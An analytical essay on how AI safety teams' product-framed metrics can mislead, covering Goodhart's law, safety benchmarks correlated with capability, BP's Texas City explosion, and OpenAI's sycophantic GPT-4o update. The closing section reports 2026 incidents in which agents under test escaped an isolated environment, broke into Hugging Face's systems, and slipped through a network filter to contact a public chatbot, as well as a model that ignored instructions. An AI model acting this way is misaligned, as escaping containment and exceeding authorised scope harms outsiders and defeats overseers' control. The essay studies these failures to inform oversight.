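Managers who fund safety work because it benefits the product will usually want a number, so they can compare that benefit with what other teams offer and later check whether the safety team delivered it. Nobody can directly measure how much harm a model will do, so the team reports a proxy, something measurable that stands in for harm. For deception, the proxy might be the share of test tasks in which the model claims to have finished work it did not do.

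This figure can be informative while the team uses it only to learn about the model. But if managers set a target, such as a rate below 2% by the launch date, engineers could meet it in several ways. They could make the model more honest, but they could also train it on tasks that closely resemble the test, or persuade the team to drop the hardest tasks as unrealistic. The reported rate would fall in each case, and managers could not tell why from the number alone.

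### Four ways a target can fail

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once people make it a target. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

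Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. Suppose a safety team tests many versions of a model and recommends the one with the best score. That version is probably safer than most, but it probably also got lucky, because luck helps a version come first. In the simplest case,

score = true safety + error,

where true safety and error are independent and normally distributed, both with mean 0 and variance 1. To find a version's expected true safety, the team multiplies its score by the share of the score's variance that comes from true safety. For a version that scores 2, this is

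2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1.

On average, half of its apparent advantage is luck. With a noisier test (error variance 3), its expected true safety would be only 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5.

No team with an inexact measure can avoid this effect, but it is fairly mild. A higher score still means a safer version on average, and a team that knows the size of the error can correct for it. In the example, a company that wants an expected true safety of 2 should require a score of 4. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this variant seems the easiest to beat.

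The correction fails if some errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, then among the very best scores, a higher score goes with less of what people wanted. A safety team could have a similar problem if a few versions of its model had accidentally been trained on the test's answers. Those versions would get the top scores however unsafe they were.

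In extremal Goodhart, a proxy that works over the usual range fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. If complaints about false reports fall from 1,000 a month to 200, the model has probably improved, but if they then fall to zero, customers may have given up complaining. The relationship between the proxy and the goal can also change because the model changes. A deception test may work well on models that cannot recognise a test and be useless for one that can.

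Causal Goodhart happens when people act on something that accompanies safety without producing it. Suppose product teams that consult safety staff early have fewer incidents, but only because careful managers both consult early and prevent incidents. If the company then requires five consultations from every team, the managers become no more careful and incidents don't fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same mistake in training. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

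Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from the aims of the people who chose the measure. A product manager whose bonus depends on the deception test might have engineers tune the model to that test. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India that may not be true. In the story, British officials offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. A company that paid its engineers for every safety flaw they fixed might likewise end up with more flaws.

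### Scores that rise with capability

A safety score can also mislead because it mostly measures something the company is improving anyway. Suppose that

score = 0.9 × capability + 0.1 × safety.

If the next model is 10 points more capable and no safer, its score rises by 9 points. To get the same rise without more capability, the safety team would have to improve safety by 90 points. The company could lose 20 points of safety, gain 10 points of capability and announce a rise of 7. A longer test would not fix this, because it would only reduce random error.

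In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how many safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, have this problem. Safetywashing is their term for misrepresenting capability improvements as safety advances. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score per model. To do this, they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores.

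The researchers then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers regarded anything below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

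| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
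| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Most tests of bias and jailbreaks did not, and neither did the tests of sycophancy and weapons knowledge, on which more capable models did worse. A company cannot raise its scores on these tests simply by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues point out that this doesn't make them good measures of safety, because a benchmark can be unrelated to capability and still measure nothing useful.

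Two measures of the same property can also differ in how strongly they correlate with accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with the language models' accuracy, because it also depends on how often a model is right. A measure of calibration error that leaves out accuracy had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score might be safe for comparing two ways to calibrate one model, but a company that used it to compare this year's model with last year's would mostly be measuring accuracy.

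A benchmark can correlate strongly with capability and still measure safety. For example, a benchmark might give capability and safety equal weight and be tested on models whose capability has three times the standard deviation of their safety. If the two are independent, the benchmark's correlation with capability is 3 / √(3² + 1²), or about 0.95. More capable models may also be safer in some ways. A model that knows more medicine will probably give fewer dangerous answers about drugs. Ren and colleagues would reply that such problems will shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on those that won't. That is sensible advice about where to put effort, but the models still become safer, even if the safety team deserves no credit for it.

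Their models are now old, but later work found similar problems. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 in their main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same subject. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative. The overall findings held for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

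One of their examples is BBQ, a test of bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new models. A company could therefore improve a model's reasoning and appear to have reduced its bias.

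Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same kind of safety also often disagreed. In one analysis, two benchmarks' agreement was better predicted by whether both used an AI model to grade answers than by whether they tested the same thing. Desai and colleagues caution that low agreement may arise because a concept like bias has many sides, rather than because the tests are badly made. Either way, a team that picks its own benchmark has some control over the result.

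Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a model could do well on the R-Judge benchmark without judging safety at all. R-Judge tests whether models can tell if records of AI agents at work are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe records equally, would give the always-"unsafe" model 0.5, no better than guessing.

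The same study shows why correlations from small samples call for caution. The correlation between recognising safe records and general knowledge was 0.85 among the first nine models but 0.16 among 20. Ren and colleagues used more than nine models, but many came from the same few developers, so the exact percentages they report may not hold for other models.

### Injury rates at Texas City

Companies in other industries have also mistaken good safety metrics for safety. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's oil refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without letting any out, while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed, escaped from a stack and exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured.

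The official investigation, the US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), concluded that BP had misjudged its process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases) because its personal injury rate was very low. Injury rates mainly reflect frequent, less serious accidents such as falls. In July 2004, the refinery's managers told a visiting executive that its injury rate was the best ever. Yet leaks and similar releases had been increasing, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked these releases but did not manage them. Senior executives decided against intervening further at the refinery because the injury rate had improved.

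The refinery's staff knew of dangers that the injury rate didn't reflect. In a survey finished two months before the explosion, workers described their managers as "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophic accidents. A business plan from the same month as the explosion warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. According to the Chemical Safety Board, a separate panel found "material deficiencies" in safety at BP's five US refineries, not only at Texas City.

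BP's incentive schemes covered personal safety but neglected process safety. The refinery's bonus formula had included the share of process safety tasks that staff completed, until the company removed it in 2003. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager said it had fallen since the removal. If the manager was right, staff neglected the work when it stopped counting towards their pay. Restoring the measure might not have been enough, because staff sometimes ticked off safety tasks without doing them. For example, they had marked an out-of-date startup procedure as current.

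At Texas City, BP treated injury rates, which measure one kind of safety, as a measure of all of it. This is not a clear case of Goodhart's law in its original sense, because the investigation does not show that injury rates once predicted explosions there and stopped doing so when BP made them a target. The relationship was probably weak all along. An AI company would make BP's mistake if it measured how often a model insults customers and concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

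### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's figures and its testers disagreed about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which turned out to be sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

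Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those for the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance.

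Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether their impressions were enough to hold back an update that had done well in every other test. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. It started to restore the old version on Monday.

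OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then checked whether users approved, so the check had the same weakness as the training. A larger A/B test would have measured approval more precisely without showing whether what users approved of was good for them. Timing made this worse, since a user can rate an answer at once but may take weeks to become dependent on a flattering model. OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its forum.

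This account comes from OpenAI itself, which calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It does not describe a safety team that argued in product terms and then lost sight of safety. Sycophancy was not among the safety criteria that could block a release, so the case supports only the narrower point that the company gave favourable product figures more weight than its testers' doubts. User feedback helped reveal the problem within days. OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice a fault that users could not see.

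### What product framing adds

Safety teams at universities and regulators also need proxies, and their tests have measurement error. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency responsible for workers' safety, had no commercial motive. But the Chemical Safety Board found that the agency concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates and paid less attention to rare disasters, much as BP did. Academic researchers also have reasons to prefer flattering measures. Ren and colleagues think that some describe capability work as safety research to win grants.

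Product framing gives a team a stronger reason to report good news. Suppose a team has five equally good tests of a model whose true safety score is 0, each with an independent, normally distributed error of variance 1. If it picks one test before seeing the results, the expected score is 0. If it runs all five and reports the highest, the expected score is about 1.16. If it reports the average, the expected score is 0 and the variance of the error falls to 0.2. Any team can report the best result, but a team that has promised management a good figure for the launch announcement will find it harder to report the average.

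Arguing for safety work in product terms also affects which harms a team measures. Ratings, complaints and usage figures cost a company little to collect, and they reflect things customers notice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and with that many users the random error in such figures can be tiny. This gives the company an advantage over a small laboratory in studying harms that users recognise, but not harms that they like or never see, for which the figures may be precise and still wrong.

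Safety scores that rise with capability are convenient for a team that has to show product value. They tend to improve with each new model, so the team can report progress without product managers having to give anything up. A team whose funding did not depend on the product would have less reason to prefer these scores, though it might still use them out of habit. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues more generally that current business practices make the failures of metrics worse.

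Product language probably makes an existing problem worse, mainly when the people who need a good number also choose how to produce it. The size of this effect is unknown because no study cited here compares safety teams with and without product ties on the same measure.

### Better ways to measure

A company can keep some test questions secret from the engineers who train the model, so that they can't train on the answers by accident or on purpose. This works best if someone outside the product organisation holds the questions. But secret questions don't help when the test measures the wrong thing. A new group of users would probably have liked the sycophantic GPT-4o too, and a more capable model would do better on unseen questions about ethics even if it were no safer.

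Changing the tests regularly makes it harder to tune a model to any one of them. Ren and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this in image recognition. Models' scores on a fixed set of difficult photographs had a correlation of 97.9% with their general accuracy, while their scores against attacks that researchers computed for each model had a correlation of −41.8%. The photographs and the attacks differ in other ways, so the result does not prove that renewing a test keeps it useful. New tests also make it hard to compare this year's model with last year's. A team can run the old and new tests side by side for a while, which costs more but shows whether an apparent improvement depends on the test.

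Reporting measures in pairs helps against extremal Goodhart. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that look harmful. A team that reports both figures can't improve both just by making the model refuse more. The tests should also resemble the model's actual work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the benchmarks it reviewed use isolated single-turn exchanges, which reveal little about an agent that works on a task for hours.

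A team can separate safety from capability by testing the same model with and without a new safety method. Ren and colleagues doubt that this practice would last, because researchers have dropped similar conventions before. They recommend measures that exclude capability by design, such as a calibration error that doesn't depend on how often the model is right. They also want developers of new safety benchmarks to report how strongly each one correlates with capability.

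After the Texas City refinery explosion, the Chemical Safety Board called on BP to use new safety indicators. According to its report, a company needs to know both whether its precautions are working, such as whether staff inspect equipment on time, and how often something nearly goes wrong. An AI company could similarly track whether it finishes its tests before each launch decision, and how often a monitor catches an agent doing something it should not. Twenty years later, the board listed tracking such indicators among the significant advances since the explosion, as Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reports. This is evidence that companies adopted the indicators, but it doesn't show how many accidents they prevented.

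After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. This addresses what went wrong with that update, but it still depends on someone being willing to delay a popular product because of an impression, which is harder to defend to management than a number.

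A company can also reward people for finding failures, and Texas City shows why it might need to. The refinery's 2005 business plan noted that staff did not report all incidents because they feared the consequences. Of eight earlier incidents involving the same venting system, three were missing from every BP database, and the company had investigated only two as safety incidents. This is good evidence against punishing people who report problems, but weaker evidence for paying them. If the company paid per failure, staff might report one flaw as ten, so someone outside the team should judge how serious each failure is. Managers also have to act on what people find. At the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only a third of the actions recommended by its own process safety investigations, and the Chemical Safety Board warned that people stop reporting problems when no one acts on their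 reports.

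## Signs that would tell the two outcomes apart

To tell whether a safety team still puts preventing harm first, an observer has to look at what the team asks for when granting the request would hurt the company, and at how management responds. Better tests can show how safe a model is, but not whether the team that ran them has kept that priority.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a safety team uses a memo about cancelled contracts to get three engineers, then keeps arguing in product terms. Five years later, it may be in one of four situations.

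| Outcome | What the team asks for | What management does |
|---|---|---|
| Influence with the goal intact | Work that prevents harm, even at some cost to the product | Agrees to some of the costly requests |
| Displacement | Work that helps the product | Agrees to most requests |
| Decoupling | Work that prevents harm, even at some cost to the product | Accepts the reports and releases the product anyway |
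| Closure | Either kind of work | Closes the team despite its product arguments |

The necessity position holds only if at least some teams reach the first outcome, because otherwise the support they win does nothing for safety. Decoupling is evidence against the premise that teams can later use their influence for safety aims, but it doesn't show that they lost those aims. Closure shows that product arguments don't guarantee a team's survival, but the necessity position doesn't include the claim that they do. A team may even close because its arguments persuaded managers. If it has described all its work as product quality, they may reasonably give that work to product engineers.

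The British bank HBOS seems to have been a case of decoupling. According to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*, the regulator knew of weaknesses in the bank's risk management from the end of 2002. In December 2004, it found that the group's risk function had improved but still lacked the necessary influence over the business. Paul Moore, the bank's former head of group regulatory risk, lost his job and later spoke publicly about its high-risk sales techniques. According to Civil Society's *HBOS whistleblower tells charities to focus on people and culture not process*, which reports a talk by Moore, the bank had a head of risk, a risk committee, an internal audit function and a non-executive board, but none of them could balance the executives' power. HBOS rejected Moore's allegations and said an independent investigation had found them untrue. Still, the existence of these committees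 would not have revealed the weakness the regulator found.

### Evidence that fits both positions

If a safety team that uses product language grows from 10 people to 40, that fits both positions. Their supporters agree that product language can win staff but disagree about what those staff go on to do. A team may also want to grow for its own sake. The London School of Economics' *Risk culture interim report* found that chief risk officers saw a larger "organisational footprint" for their function as a way to improve their firms' attitudes to risk. But a larger team can do more for whatever goal it has.

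Published evaluations are ambiguous for a similar reason. A team that wants to prevent harm publishes test results so that others can check them, but a team that has come to serve the product also publishes them, because good results attract customers. The number of evaluations therefore doesn't help distinguish the two, though their contents may, for instance if a company publishes a result that loses it a contract. Safety marketing is even weaker evidence, since a company can advertise its safety team whether or not anyone listens to that team.

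Research on risk management has the same difficulty. Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, point out that surveys record the spread of risk departments, committees and specialist staff, but not how often those staff stopped a risky project. A count of AI companies with safety teams would likewise not show how often those teams stopped one.

### Signs from cases of conflict

Kaplan and Mikes argue that firms reveal how much risk they really accept when they are forced to make trade-offs, not in their standard statements. The most useful signs of what has happened to a safety team therefore come from cases where preventing harm would be bad for the product, or where the team's work is no longer needed for the product.

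| Sign | Influence with the goal intact | Displacement | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work with a product cost | Management funds some | Team rarely proposes any | Mostly insiders |
| Release stopped for a failure customers would not notice | Happens occasionally | Almost never happens | Outsiders, if announced; insiders can check the reason |
| Share of projects with no product benefit | Stays substantial | Shrinks towards zero | Insiders |
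| Projects that survive a budget cut | Include some with no product benefit | Nearly all help the product | Mostly insiders |
| Response when every new model does well on a test | Team replaces the test | Team keeps reporting it | Outsiders, if the tests are public |
| Who hires, promotes and hears reports | People outside product management have a say | Product managers decide | Partly outsiders |
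| Goal that staff state in private | Preventing harm | Improving the product | Insiders and interviewers |

Any of these signs can mislead. A company may fund costly safety work because a law requires it, in which case the safety team may have had no influence. It may also fund research with no product benefit because it wants to attract well-known researchers. An observer should find out who proposed the work and whether managers had another reason to agree.

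A stopped release is probably the clearest sign, but a company can cite safety when it delays a model that was late anyway or cost too much to run. How the delay ended helps show whether safety was the real reason. It probably was if managers waited until the team had repeated its tests, and probably wasn't if they released the model without new tests as soon as they had enough computing power.

A safety team can have influence without stopping anything. In *Managing Risks* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2012), Gregoriy Zhikarev, a risk manager at JP Morgan, describes portfolio managers who bring him three trades that may all add to the same type of risk. Nine times out of ten, he says, the manager does not want that, and they redesign the trades together. A count of stopped trades would miss his influence. But those managers had their own reasons to avoid the risk, so we learn more from the example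 about shared interests than about failures that only the safety team minds.

The share of projects with no product benefit depends on who classifies them. A team that is good at justifying safety work in product terms will have recorded a product benefit for almost all its work, including tests it wanted for other reasons. The share can also fall while the team does more work that has no product benefit. If two of a team's four projects have no product benefit, and it later has three such projects out of twelve, the share drops from 50% to 25% even though the number has risen.

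After a budget cut, the surviving projects mainly reflect managers' priorities. To learn about the team's own priorities, an observer would need to know which projects it fought to keep. More generally, refused requests help to distinguish decoupling from displacement. Many refusals suggest that the team still asks for work managers don't want. It is harder to interpret a lack of refusals, because managers may be generous or the team may have stopped asking.

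Replacing a saturated test is weak evidence that a team has kept its safety goal, since the team may only want a test that leaves room to show progress at the next launch. What the new test measures is better evidence, especially if it covers failures that customers would not notice. Hiring and reporting arrangements are causes of drift more than signs of it. A team may keep its goal under a sympathetic product manager, or lose it while reporting to a board that never asks questions.

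Private statements are better evidence than memos, since employees often give economic reasons in public for things they want for other reasons. But people can sincerely state the original goal while choosing projects by product value. An interviewer could ask recent recruits why the team does its work, and ask everyone about the last request they made expecting managers to refuse it. Staff who noticed the team drifting and objected may have left, so former members are worth interviewing too, although some may have grievances.

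### An example with probabilities

To weigh a sign, an observer can compare how likely it would be under each outcome. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

odds after the sign = odds before it × P(sign | influence) / P(sign | displacement),

where "influence" means influence with the goal intact. Suppose that in any one year, a team with influence has a probability of 0.3 of getting a release stopped at real cost to the company, and a displaced team has a probability of 0.05. An observer who starts with even odds and then sees such a stop should change them to 0.3 / 0.05 = 6 to 1, which makes the probability of influence 6/7, or 86%. The table compares this with three other observations, again with invented numbers.

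| Observation in one year | Probability under influence | Probability under displacement | Probability of influence afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Costly stop | 0.30 | 0.05 | 86% |
| Team growth | 0.80 | 0.70 | 53% |
| No costly stop | 0.70 | 0.95 | 42% |
| Delay that the company attributes to safety | 0.30 | 0.20 | 60% |

The last row accounts for companies that cite safety when a release is delayed for other reasons. If companies often do this, an outsider who reads the announcement learns much less than an insider who knows the real reason.

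One year without a stop is only weak evidence that the team lacks influence, but three in a row would lower the probability that the team has influence to 29%, if the years were independent. If no model had a serious failure in that time, however, a team with influence would have had nothing to stop, so the observer should hardly change the estimate.

Five years of team growth would raise the probability of influence to 66% if each year were independent evidence. But when a company's revenue is rising fast, managers may enlarge every team each year, in which case the later years would add almost no evidence beyond the first year.

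The result for a costly stop also depends on displaced teams almost never getting one. If their probability of getting one were 0.15 instead of 0.05, a stop would raise the probability of influence to only 67%. Adding decoupling as a third possible outcome also lowers the result. If all three outcomes are equally likely at first, and decoupled teams also have a 0.05 probability of getting a stop, a stop raises the probability of influence from 33% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 75%.

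### Time and comparison

A team that will keep its goal and a team that will lose it may spend their first two years doing the same work. Both reduce false reports and jailbreaks, win product managers' trust and put off difficult requests. A team could make the difference easier to see by writing down at the start what it will ask for later, such as to have a third of its staff testing rare situations by the end of the third year. If that date passes without a request, its members should be able to explain why in terms of harm.

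Timing also matters. A former chief risk officer of Infosys, an Indian IT services company, told Kaplan and Mikes that everyone manages risk in bad times, and that the strong test is whether top managers stand behind their risk staff in good times. Even a team with little influence may get a launch delayed just after a scandal, so a delay is better evidence of the team's influence when the product is selling well and nobody is complaining.

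Researchers could learn more by following the same staff for years. In *How do risk managers become influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) studied risk managers at two UK banks over five years. They examined how the risk managers built personal connections with decision makers, and how they adopted and adapted tools to inform those decision makers ("toolmaking"). They stress toolmaking because experts compete for managers' attention, and because earlier research had concentrated on formal structures and personal connections.

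*How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013) reports that two banks, which it calls Saxon and Anglo, gave their risk groups the same influence in theory. In practice, Saxon's group contributed to important work in every part of the bank, while few people at Anglo noticed theirs except on its specialist subjects. Saxon's risk managers looked for important issues where they could apply their expertise, and developed tools such as quarterly risk reports. They included business managers' insights and made sure everyone could understand the findings, but kept control of how the tools worked.

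This suggests that formal authority is a poor guide to a team's influence. Saxon's group also offers some support for seeing product language as translation, since it made its work easy to understand while keeping control of its tools. But a safety team whose goals had been displaced could also take part in critical work throughout a company. A similar study of AI safety teams would have to record which tests the teams requested, which they stopped requesting, and how often managers listened to them.

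The study would also need to include teams that refused to use product language, and these may be hard to find. Suppose 20 teams use product language and all survive, but only five keep their goal of preventing harm. Another 20 refuse to use it, 18 of them close, and the remaining two keep their goal. Among the surviving teams, 25% of those using product language kept their goal, compared with 100% of those refusing it. Among all the teams that started, the figures are 25% and 10%. Studying only the survivors would make product language look harmful, even though in this example it left more teams working to prevent harm.

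### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders can see announced delays, published tests and the departure of well-known staff, but not the requests that managers refused, let alone those the safety team decided not to make. Both kinds of request are among the best evidence of whether the team's goal has changed.

A company could let outside evaluators work inside it. They could compare the team's first list of ideas with the proposals it submitted, check who ended each delay, and interview new recruits without their managers present. The evaluators might drift too. Kaplan and Mikes warn that risk managers who work within a business unit may "go native" and become deal makers instead of questioning deals. An evaluator who hopes for a job at the company would have a similar incentive. Short postings and pay from another source might help, although evaluators who leave quickly will know less about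 how the company works.

The company could also publish how many costly safety requests it received and granted each year. These figures would be informative at first. But once customers or regulators began to judge companies by them, staff could submit several small requests that managers were sure to grant, and the figures would no longer be a good measure of influence.

### Arrangements that might prevent drift

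NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs unmanned space missions, shows how a reserved budget can work. After costly failures in the 1990s, investigations found that its risk staff had concentrated on quality-control checklists and overlooked other dangers, such as engineers using English instead of metric units. JPL then hired an experienced engineer, Gentry Lee, to develop a new approach. In the system Kaplan and Mikes describe, independent technical experts challenge each project's engineers and decide how much money and time the project must hold in reserve. A simple extension of an earlier mission needs a financial reserve of 10% to 20%, while an entirely new component could need 50% to 75%. JPL has deferred or cancelled projects that could not afford the recommended reserves.

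An AI company could reserve staff, computing power and time for safety tests in the same way, setting aside more for a new kind of agent than for a minor update. The safety team could then choose some tests by expected harm without finding a product benefit for each. But JPL is a favourable case because its engineers want the spacecraft to work, so the reserve protects their own project, whereas an AI company's tests may protect only people outside it. Lee also believed he would not have received the authority or resources for his process without the earlier failures. Kaplan and Mikes chose organisations whose risk programmes had lasted at least five years with top management's active support, so these cases don't show how often such programmes fail.

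Statistical evidence from banks supports separate reporting lines. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared how US banks organised risk management in 2006 with their results from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had significantly better stock returns and returns on equity than other banks, while those whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most of the other risk-management arrangements in the study had no significant relationship with performance, which is another reason not to judge a company by its committees.

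Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at US bank holding companies. Between 1995 and 2010, companies with a higher score went on to have less exposure to extreme losses and a higher return on assets. A cautious bank might hire a strong risk officer and also take fewer risks for other reasons, so a 2010 version of the study allowed for lasting differences between banks and for the possibility that risk-taking affects risk controls. It still found that stronger controls went with lower risk.

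These studies measure losses to banks and their shareholders. Directors who want to protect shareholders from a crash may have little reason to stop a model that harms strangers, so reporting to the board helps an AI safety team only if the directors also take responsibility for that harm. Appointing a strong risk officer can also look like a mistake in good times. Aebi and colleagues note that banks earned returns on equity of around 30% before the crisis, and that an officer who insisted on less risk might have left shareholders with lower returns than rival banks earned.

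Moore wanted the HBOS risk department to report to a non-executive director, a board member who does not manage the bank. Insurance Times' *The latest meltdown reveals that impartial risk control has not moved on* adds that this works only if the director has no financial, professional or friendship ties to the chief executive.

Too much separation can make a risk function ineffective. According to Kaplan and Mikes, Saxon's chief risk officer said that the risk function had once been "so independent as to be totally irrelevant", because it wrote criticisms of the business after the fact. Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, found a related trade-off in case studies of two banks and 53 interviews at five others. Risk staff devoted to measurement were better at creating a distinct, independent function but seemed to contribute little to discussions of dangers that nobody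 could measure. Staff who were more sceptical of measurement appeared to deliberately blur the boundary with the business to influence its decisions.

Three of the financial firms Kaplan and Mikes studied split risk management between two groups. Experienced risk managers worked within the business and advised on decisions, while a separate central group checked compliance. At JP Morgan Private Bank, the embedded risk managers reported both to executives in the business and to the independent risk function. An AI company could similarly have some safety staff work with product teams and describe risks in product terms, while others choose tests by expected harm and report to the board. The independent group would also need a say in the embedded staff's promotions, or product managers would still control their careers. Kaplan and Mikes make the senior risk officer, and ultimately the chief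 executive, responsible for preventing embedded staff from adopting the priorities of the business they advise. That helps little if the pressure comes from the chief executive.

A team could also state both reasons in every proposal with very little effort. In the memo about the three engineers, it would mention injured patients as well as cancelled contracts, and say that tests for deception should continue even if customers stop complaining. A manager who approved the memo would have accepted that condition, and newcomers could read why the work began. Rode and colleagues recommended combining the two kinds of argument, but they did not test this, because no group in their experiment heard both.

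Staff might simply copy the statement of harm from one proposal to the next. A method from Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, might make the statement more useful. According to Kaplan and Mikes, its managers and board use a scale from 1 (never) to 5 to discuss how willing they are to sacrifice each objective, such as safety or revenue growth, for the others. At later reviews, managers can compare their decisions with the ratings. If an AI company rated the prevention of deception at 1 and its launch dates at 4, a board member could check whether the company delayed a launch when the two conflicted.

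## What the record of AI companies shows

Companies rarely publish the memos in which safety staff ask for engineers, computing power or a delay. Events at AI companies from 2023 to December 2026 therefore mostly show whether safety work lost out to product work, not whether arguing for it in product terms caused the result. A company may stop a training run, for example, because its staff argued well, because one of its own rules required it, or because an accident frightened its leaders. Most of the cases also come from OpenAI, so they are weak evidence about other companies.

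### Stopped training and a cancelled release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

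OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the slowdown: the attack, and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was not involved in the attack. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

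On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and reached a public chatbot. It sent the chatbot 18 requests for help with its task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI ended the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had verified a fix and attacked the system again in tests. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* adds that the company decided not to resume training the model involved, although the training had correctly penalised its behaviour.

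OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that OpenAI considered the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions.

Customer harm explains the cancelled release better than it explains the pauses. A model that ignores instructions is a poor product whatever else it might do, so a quality assurance team could have made the same decision. OpenAI also launched GPT-6.1 Sol the same week at a fifth of Astra's price, so it had something else to sell. The agents involved in the pauses, by contrast, misbehaved during tests or training, and their victims were outsiders. A manager who looked only at complaints and cancelled contracts would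 have had little reason to stop.

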